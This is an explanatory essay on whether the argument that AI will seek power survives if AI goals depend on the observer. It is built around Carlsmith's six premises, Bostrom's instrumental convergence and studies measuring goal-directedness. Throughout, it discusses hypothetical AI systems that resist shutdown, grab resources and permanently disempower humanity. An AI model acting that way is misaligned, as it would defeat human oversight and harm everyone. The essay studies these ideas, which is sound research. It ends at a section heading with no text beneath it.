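# Whether AI risk arguments survive if goal-directedness is observer-relative

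## The argument from power-seeking and the doubt about goals

According to the argument from power-seeking, advanced AI systems could permanently take control of the future from humans. The reasoning is that AI systems will have goals and power is useful for almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek power, including power over people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the central idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out the whole argument premise by premise.

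The outline depends on statements that an AI system pursues some goal. Such a statement is a *goal ascription*, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that goal ascriptions are *observer-relative*, meaning that they are true of a system only given how some observer describes, uses or interprets it. The argument from power-seeking seems to need facts about a system's goals that hold independently of any observer, but whether it actually needs them depends on what its premises claim.

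### Carlsmith's six premises

The premise names below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by David Thorstad, a critic of the argument. The claims and probabilities are Carlsmith's, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. | 65% |
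| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
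| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic cut in how good humanity's future could realistically be. | 95% |

The product of these figures is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he calls the numbers unstable. With low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

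The argument applies only to systems that meet the three conditions in Possibility. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and acts on the resulting plans. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and would use the prediction in its planning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith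 judged that AI agents already planned, followed through on their plans and cared about consequences, at least in weak forms. He was less sure that they cared about consequences far enough in the future, or that they considered plans for taking power at all.

Objectives first appear in agentic planning and return in the full wording of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, where systems seek power "because of problems with their objectives". That clause separates misaligned behavior from other failures. If a system trades shares to make money and loses it by misjudging a price, its behavior is unintended, but the cause is poor judgment, not its objectives. Carlsmith compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company, and a failure of competence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behavior also need not involve power-seeking. He imagines a system that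 runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted town B supplied too. People in town B may suffer badly, but the human future is safe as long as the system does not hack into extra computers or resist its own removal.

He requires fairly little of a system for it to count as having objectives. His model case is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who has a picture of which actions lead to which outcomes and chooses actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. An AI system has to do something "close enough" to this to justify similar predictions. He stipulates that any difference between really planning and behaving just like a planner does not matter for prediction. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its objectives or maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes,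 weighted by their probabilities. Its objectives may be complicated or short-term, and they may change with circumstances. It may also be hard to tell whether a given system is planning. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not meet this standard. AlphaGo does, and he leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, does too.

Someone who thinks that goals are observer-relative could accept much of Carlsmith's vocabulary, since he uses "objectives" largely as a tool for prediction. But Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both treat a fault in the objectives as the cause of power-seeking, and a summary that predicts behavior well is not obviously a cause of that behavior. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to decide when unintended behavior comes from bad objectives and when it comes from something else. He also lists muddiness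 about agency and planning among the most likely ways for the argument to mislead.

### Instrumental convergence

Nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have. The prediction that they will seek power rests instead on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as resources and continued operation, help with very many different final goals and so are likely to be pursued. (A final goal is something that an agent values for its own sake.) For example, a robot has to keep existing whether its goal is to fetch coffee or to make paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) presents instrumental convergence as a way to predict something about the means an agent will choose without knowing its final goals, as long as the agent is at least minimally rational about means.

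Each of the three parts of Bostrom's statement refers to goals. He writes that certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He says this holds "for a wide range of final goals" and of situations, and concludes that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

"The agent's goal" presupposes that the agent has a goal, against which an observer can measure help and hindrance. "A wide range of final goals" covers possible goals, whether or not any actual machine has them. Money and energy would help with a great many aims even if no machine ever had one, although someone must still decide which aims to count. "Pursued" refers to what actual systems will do. Thorstad separates the claim that some things would help with many goals, which he calls Goal Realization, from the claim that many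 agents would pursue those things, which he calls Goal Pursuit, and he argues that the second is much harder to establish. The doubt about goals barely affects Goal Realization, which is mostly about the world and what it takes to change it. It matters more for Goal Pursuit, which is about the systems themselves.

Bostrom discusses five kinds of convergent value: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He derives each from an agent's final goals, but some depend on those goals more than others. More energy or computing power lets a system do more under almost any account of its goals. But if no fact settles what a system's goal is, it is unclear what the system would be protecting by keeping its goals unchanged. Bostrom says little about what it means to have a goal. He remarks that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations,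 the set may need to be functionally integrated with the way the agent makes decisions. Yet he also allows that a very intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that gives a small example of convergent behavior. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these agents, but we don't need to settle that to report that they took control of the ramps.

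His version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only systems that have all three of his properties and already plan in pursuit of problematic objectives. He says we should expect such systems, by default, to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. He presents this as an empirical claim that training might prove false. He also suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term, since having more options makes it more likely that a preferred outcome is within reach. This comes close to a definition that mentions no particular goal, on which *power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes.

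In the later essay, Carlsmith says that he had left the idea too vague. Showing that an AI has some incentive to seek power is not enough, just as an employee who could use more money may still not hack the payroll. The argument must also consider how content the AI would be with its best alternative, how it regards the chance of failure, and what it would be unwilling to do along the way. This makes the argument more careful but also more dependent on facts about motivation. The exception is an AI that could take over very easily in many different ways, for which even a weak preference for having power might be enough. Tarsney reaches a similar view more formally, concluding that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

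### Policy, reward function and training

Engineers mostly train modern AI systems rather than write objectives into them. A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or outcomes. One for the thermostat might be R(T) = −(T − 20)², where T is the room temperature. This reward is zero at 20 degrees and falls as the room gets hotter or colder. *Training* adjusts the policy to increase the reward. An engineer could try many switching temperatures, add up the reward from each over a week, and keep the best. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built on this idea, the usual total is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states and γ is a number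 between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The engineer ends up with a switching point, and nothing in the finished thermostat calculates R. But people also use reward functions to represent what a finished system wants, and it is easy to confuse the two uses. Carlsmith gives an example, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, where a system may not want what it was rewarded for. Suppose that training rewards a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and that a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to find the exit, or it may learn to find green arrows. Both goals fit its behavior so far. This is a case of *underdetermination*, where several different goal ascriptions fit the same evidence. A maze with the arrow away from the exit would tell them apart.

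Some disagreements would survive any such test. If someone held a candle next to the thermostat's sensor, the heating would stay off while the room went cold. This is a *disposition*, a fact about what a system would do in a given situation, and it holds even if nobody ever lights the candle. One observer can say that the thermostat still aims at a room temperature of 20 degrees but is mistaken about the temperature, while another can say that it aims at a sensor reading of 20 degrees and is succeeding. They disagree about its goal even though they agree on everything it would ever do.

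### The doubt and the simplest reply

The simplest form of the doubt is that if "this system has goal G" is true only relative to a description, a premise that uses the sentence may have no fixed truth value. Similarly, "the church is on the left" is neither true nor false until someone says which way the traveler is facing. Carlsmith's 65% for Power-Seeking would have the same problem if the premise were true of a system under one description and false under another, and there were no reason to prefer either description.

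Computer scientists have raised versions of this doubt. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary commitments, such as where one draws the boundary between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The two sides agree about what follows from frame-dependence but disagree about whether to accept it. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, more bluntly criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The post grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI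 as though it had agency and preferences.

The simplest reply is that a machine that empties bank accounts and shuts down power stations harms people however we describe it. Yudkowsky and Soares's use of "want" fits this reply. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, treats such behavior as a matter of degree, noting that wasps can handle a wider range of problems than thermostats.

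The doubt and the reply can both be right, because they may concern different premises. The reply is strongest on whether humanity has permanently lost power, since that is a question about humanity. It is slightly weaker on Catastrophe, because Carlsmith allows that how bad losing power would be depends partly on what sort of future the systems would try to create. The doubt applies to Possibility, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, which explicitly mention objectives. The reply alone also gives no reason to expect the harm. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that one can talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes without using words like "agency" or "objectives", but then has to explain why they would behave that way, and he thinks instrumental convergence is the best explanation available.

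Carlsmith does sketch a version without goals. Suppose that a system's behavior promotes outcomes of type X in a wide range of complex circumstances, that we should expect this behavior to carry over to a new circumstance, and that gaining power there would promote X. Then we should expect the system to gain power there. This version depends mostly on the behavior carrying over, and Carlsmith thinks the case is weaker if training has selected against any power-seeking that the trainers could see. He still finds the argument strongest when it assumes something like planning in pursuit of objectives. Someone also has to choose X, because behavior that reliably promotes one type of outcome usually promotes others too, as the thermostat keeps both a room and a sensor at 20 degrees.

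## What it means for a goal to depend on the observer

Carlsmith's version of the argument without goals still leaves someone to choose which type of outcome a system promotes. People who say that goals depend on the observer often have a choice like this in mind, but the phrase covers at least four different claims:

- The assignment claim: a machine's goals are not intrinsic to it, because people assign them by using or interpreting the machine in a certain way.
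- The prediction claim: a system has whichever goals best predict its behavior, and rival goal ascriptions may tie.
- The frame claim: a goal ascription has a definite answer only once someone has fixed a *frame*, meaning the choices that have to come before any test of it, such as where the system ends, which variables count and which goals to consider.
- The emptiness claim: any behavior fits any goal, so goal ascriptions tell us nothing.

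Only the emptiness claim would make Carlsmith's premises about objectives worthless as written. Under the other three claims, some goal ascriptions can be better than others, but what makes one better differs from claim to claim.

### Relative to a frame or up to the observer

Velocity is relative to a reference frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 meter per second while the train moves along the track at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 meter per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither figure is more real than the other, so "how fast is the passenger moving?" has no answer until someone names a frame. Once we name the track, the answer is 31 whatever anyone thinks, and a person sitting on the train can work it out as well as a person on the platform. *Wigner's Frame* (2025), a work on quantum mechanics,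 makes a similar point about physical states. If states are relative to a whole reference frame rather than to each observer, then all observers in that frame presumably have access to the same facts.

Some facts about the passenger are also *frame-invariant*, meaning they are the same in every frame. In both frames, the passenger moves 1 meter per second faster than the train and eventually reaches the front carriage. So someone who accepts the frame claim can still ask which facts about an AI system are frame-invariant.

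The comparison has limits. Anyone who knows the velocity in one frame can calculate it in the other (here, by adding 30), but nobody has a similar rule for goal ascriptions. The train and the track are also equally good frames in physics, whereas some ways of describing a machine seem much worse than others.

### Goals that people assign

The assignment claim rests on a distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Intrinsic features, such as photosynthesis in green leaves, belong to a thing regardless of what anyone thinks, while observer-relative features depend on how people use or think of it. In Searle's example, an object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it or thought of it as one.

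Searle argues that computation is something people assign to a physical system. A circuit handles 0s and 1s only because people let certain voltages stand for them, and they could have used other voltages or water pipes instead. On the textbook definition of computation, he argues, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. A stricter definition, such as one that requires the right causal relations between states, might exclude the wall, but Searle thinks computation would still be assigned by people.

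Goals may or may not be observer-relative in the way Searle says computation is. He contrasts computers with thermostats and carburetors, which we define by their physical effects. If "the thermostat aims at 20 degrees" means only that it brings the room back to 20 degrees after many kinds of disturbance, people could discover that this is true, just as they could discover that a heart pumps blood. But on Searle's view, if the sentence means that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, people have read the wanting into the thermostat.

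Searle also denies that an assigned program explains anything by itself. Knowing that a machine follows a certain pattern lets us predict later stages from earlier ones, but only the hardware causes them. If the same is true of goals, it is a problem for Carlsmith's premises about misaligned systems, which treat bad objectives as a cause, but much less of a problem for predictions. Searle's argument also doesn't support the emptiness claim, because he sets no limits in advance on the patterns that people could discover in nature. He later used the distinction against Bostrom in a review.

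### Goals that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a way of predicting behavior that he calls the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. We can often predict that a chess program will move its queen out of danger, for example, without knowing anything about its code or circuits. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that this method predicts its behavior.

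Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that goals don't exist only in the mind of whoever is predicting, and illustrates this with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It then adds random noise, so much in one picture that no bars remain visible. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are still there, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this message is no shorter than sending every dot.

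Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. By this standard, "it goes wherever the cheese is" describes a real pattern in a mouse's movements if the sentence plus its exceptions is shorter than a list of all the movements. People's senses and interests affect which patterns they notice, but not which patterns exist.

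However, more than one pattern may exist in the same data. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Both interpretations are compact and reliable over the long run, and both sometimes fail. If Ella kills herself, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs, and that the choice would then be "up to the observer".

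The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do, whereas the two temperature scales are different ways of describing the same weather. Ella's case also differs from that of the thermostat and the candle, where both observers agreed on everything the thermostat would do.

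Dennett presents the tie as a possibility and gives no real example of a person or machine with two such interpretations. He also accepts that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for example if its defender has to say that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But ties may be more common with AI systems than with people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with an animal we can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing, and use them to infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two may give the same predictions.

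Unlike Searle, Dennett holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power, because changing what the pattern describes changes what happens next. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would presumably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning to passersby predicts this better than the color of its lettering. If he is right, a system's objectives can cause its behavior even if nothing inside it looks like a statement of those objectives. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are agents. The prediction claim therefore leaves open whether a goal is a real feature that explains behavior (goal realism) or whether talk of goals only classifies patterns of behavior (goal reductionism).

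### Four choices behind calling something an agent

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the most direct case for the frame claim. It adopts a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. It then argues that nobody can check for any of these properties without first choosing a frame of reference.

The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the choice of boundary with a person using a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. If an AI system processes its observations with a neural network, we can count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which we choose. Still, this is the least troubling of the four choices, because two people who draw different boundaries are asking about different systems,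 like two people who weigh a car with and without its driver. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

Whether a system is the source of its own actions can also depend on the observer, though it seems clear that a bird flaps its own wings and that a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not knock itself down. Kenton and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of variables and how they affect one another. They note that the result depends on which variables the modeler includes, so the method may find an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another.

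The choice of goal matters most here. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues say that any such principle is part of the frame. One candidate is Dennett's test of whether ascribing the goal is useful. On this view, the prediction claim is a special case of the frame claim, because it amounts to a rule for choosing among frames.

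Whether a policy is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior we count. Most policies produce different actions in different situations, but a fixed policy always responds the same way to the same input. An observer who counts any change in output as adaptation will call such a policy adaptive, but one who requires the policy itself to change will not.

These four cases show, as the frame claim holds, that people have to make choices before they can say whether something is an agent, but they don't show that all choices are equally good. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and a principle could be defensible only if some frames were better than others. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also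 defines an agent relative to chosen variables and time horizons, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect". It uses the choices to help specify what is under discussion, and holds them fixed when it compares systems.

### Whether any behavior fits any goal

Support for the emptiness claim is mainly mathematical. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites early work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behavior. They found that the zero reward function fits every policy. If R(s) = 0 for every state s, every policy gets a total reward of 0, so every policy is optimal.

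The result shows that a goal ascription can fit all of a system's behavior and still be uninformative. But it is much weaker than the emptiness claim, since it covers only the zero reward function and others that give every state the same number. If we assume that a thermostat acts optimally, the earlier reward function, −(T − 20)², does not fit one that keeps the room at 30 degrees when it could keep it at 20. The zero reward function also fails Dennett's test for a real pattern, because it allows every possible movement and so does not shorten a description of the actual ones.

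To get closer to the emptiness claim, we have to drop the assumption that the system acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do this by dividing a policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the system's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, since we can define a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

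For example, suppose that a mouse always steps toward the cheese. At least three pairs fit its behavior:

| Planner | Reward for a step toward the cheese | Reward for a step away | Predicted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the step with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Toward |
| Choose the step with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Toward |
| Step toward the cheese regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Toward |

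A mouse that moves toward cheese may like cheese and choose well, dislike cheese and choose badly, or care about nothing and act out of habit. Watching it for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behavior in every situation, including situations that never arise.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair, and they show that pairs of the three kinds in the table are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite.

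The pair in the top row has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the mouse does. This looks sensible for the mouse, but if we described a person this way, every slip and bad bet would count as exactly what the person wanted. A more reasonable description would have to include the person's biases and the strength of each one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would make it more complex than the unreasonable descriptions, though they present this step as a conjecture. Their proofs about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since we could always invent a language in which any description we chose is very short.

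How much this matters depends on why we want to know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that learn what people want so they can help. A helper that relied on the top row would bring the mouse cheese, while one that relied on the middle row would take the cheese away. If we only want to know what the mouse will do, the rows give the same prediction. For a machine, the difference between the top two rows may be only notation, because engineers can describe the same program as maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost.

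The theorem therefore supports the emptiness claim only for an observer who knows only the policy and assumes nothing about how the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree in their judgments of one another, so they presumably share many of these assumptions. An observer who assumes that a system acts optimally can determine its reward function, apart from harmless rescaling, by watching it in a wide enough range of environments. These assumptions are part of a frame, so the theorem is better evidence for the frame claim than for the emptiness claim.

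### A formula for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes much as a reward function does. They then ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues that utility function than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

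MEG(π, U) = max over π′ in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy and U is the utility function being tested. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action the system takes, x is the information the decision depends on, and n is the number of available actions. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. M(U) is a set of model policies. For each achievable level of expected utility, it contains the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, so it includes policies that pursue U badly as well as those that pursue it perfectly. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of a random guess.

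The main example is again a mouse, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

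The measure handles the zero reward function well. If every outcome has the same utility, M(U) contains only the random policy, which predicts no better than a random guess, so MEG is 0 for every system. But the measure does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because multiplying U by −1 leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues say we could give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance. This would be an extra convention of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

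Several other choices are left to the modeler:

- Which variables count as decisions and which as outcomes. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any policy without randomness can get the maximum score, so it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text. If the system pursues something that the modeler left out, the score may be misleadingly low.
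- How finely to divide the variables. "Cheese or no cheese" may give a different score from a list of kinds and amounts of cheese.
- Which utility functions to consider when the goal is unknown. The score is then the highest that any of them achieves.
- Which situations to average over. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

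Once someone has made these choices, the score is the same whoever calculates it, just as the passenger's velocity is the same for everyone who uses the track as the frame. The calculation requires the ability to try out different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be impractical for large systems.

One of their experiments shows that the goal that best predicts a system's behavior can differ from the goal built into it. An agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region in steps and calculated an optimal policy for each size. Measured against the true reward function, goal-directedness fell as the region grew, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the optimal policy led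 to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted it better than the true reward function did. If a system's goals are whatever best predicts it, then this agent's goal was narrower than the one for which its policy was optimal.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that bears on instrumental convergence. If a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate outcome, then by their measure the system is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the later one. For example, a machine that could affect the number of paperclips only by earning money would score at least as high for money as for paperclips. Bostrom's argument depends on distinguishing means from final goals, and this measure can't do that in such cases.

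### Missing cheese, black holes and 1,000 networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In several of their arguments, they change the mouse example to challenge MEG.

In one version there is no cheese, so every way of walking around is equally good for obtaining it, and random wandering looks the same as determined pursuit. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out in a footnote that 0 is the highest score any behavior could get in that grid, so a mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that ignores it get the same score. The two mice still have different dispositions, since only one of them would run to the cheese if someone put some down. The example shows that MEG measures how much evidence of a goal there is in a particular environment. MacDermott and colleagues describe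 it the same way and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. As long as both directions lead to the same utility, MEG is 0, for the same reason that it is 0 for the zero reward function. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalize the example. A modeler could get a different answer by valuing one route more than the other, but would then be asking about a different goal.

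The problem of granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later, and it may not want cheese at all, just relief from hunger. More generally, it is hard to distinguish a goal with certain conditions from one with the same conditions and one more. Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, we could swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first and see whether it still goes. To that extent the problem is ordinary underdetermination, which more evidence can reduce. But we can always think of another condition to add, and someone has to decide which differences are worth testing. This supports the frame claim and makes ties between rival ascriptions more likely.

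Rajcic and Søgaard add a case with two mice, in which each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The version of MEG described above covers only one agent, and methods for several agents quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a practical limit on the method, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

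Rajcic and Søgaard's only experiment looks for goals inside a system instead of studying its behavior. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With enough networks for a reliable result, these classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems do not directly encode their goals. In their view, networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

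A test this small cannot support such a general conclusion. The networks only sorted data points into classes and did not act in an environment, so a "goal" here is just the task a network learned. A network's weights determine everything it will do. As long as the two tasks call for different answers, running a network on examples of both would show which one it had learned. The information was therefore in the weights, but the classifiers failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier may be to blame, although they think there is a deeper reason. The experiment is some evidence against reading goals directly from raw weights, but it has little bearing on methods that examine a network while it is running.

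### The search for an objective criterion

Other researchers look for a criterion in a system's structure. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, which objected that frame-dependence would make agency a matter of perspective, sorts systems into three classes. In Class I, the output R(t) is the input I(t), scaled up or down, plus noise: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). Class II systems transform the input in a more complicated way and can have memory, but the transformation never changes. In Class III, the system's own past activity changes the transformation. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

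This criterion still seems to depend on how the system is described, though not on anyone's opinion. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for a controller that switches fully on or off. The difference may be whether the description includes the feedback from the room. Even a perfect test for agency would not identify which goal an agent has.

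*A Matter of Time* (2026) comes closer to saying what the goal is, at least for living things. It defines goal-directedness as maintenance that is biased toward keeping the system viable, and it aims to make claims about agency that experiments could refute. But researchers must still state the scale at which they describe the system, which is one of the choices in a frame. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a mathematical check for whether a machine's internal dynamics are consistent with certain beliefs and a goal. The check has a definite answer, but someone must first supply the model of the machine and the problem it is supposedly solving.

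A different approach is to interfere with a system and see whether its apparent goal survives. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's graded test of whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. At the lowest level, the system only reacts. At the second, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at the third, it keeps the goal within a single context. Because these tests reveal dispositions that are the same for every observer, they can refute many goal ascriptions, which counts against the emptiness claim. The tester still has to decide which goal to test for and how much interference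 it should survive.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, also address the difficulty that a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. They first estimate a model's relevant abilities in controlled settings, then compare its performance on a larger task with the best that a model with those abilities could do. They found that goal-directedness in this sense is measurably different from performance and generalizes across tasks. This is good evidence that, once we have specified the task, there is a fact about how fully a model uses its abilities to do it. It does not establish which goal the model has when nobody has given it one, so it is consistent with the frame claim.

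In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved step by step toward a goal square on a grid. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The researchers then trained probes, small programs used to decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded maps and plans.

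In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, unlike Rajcic and Søgaard's, something inside the system corresponds to part of the goal ascription. It doesn't correspond to all of it, because a system can represent where a square is without trying to reach it. Arghal and colleagues also chose what the probes should look for and had told the model its goal.

Some of the behavior was harder to interpret. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. We could say that the model had one goal and was easily distracted, or that it also had a weak goal of collecting keys, and both descriptions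 fit these figures. More experiments might favor one description, but only after someone had decided what would count as wanting the key.

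## Searle's objection and the reply that harm is the same under any description

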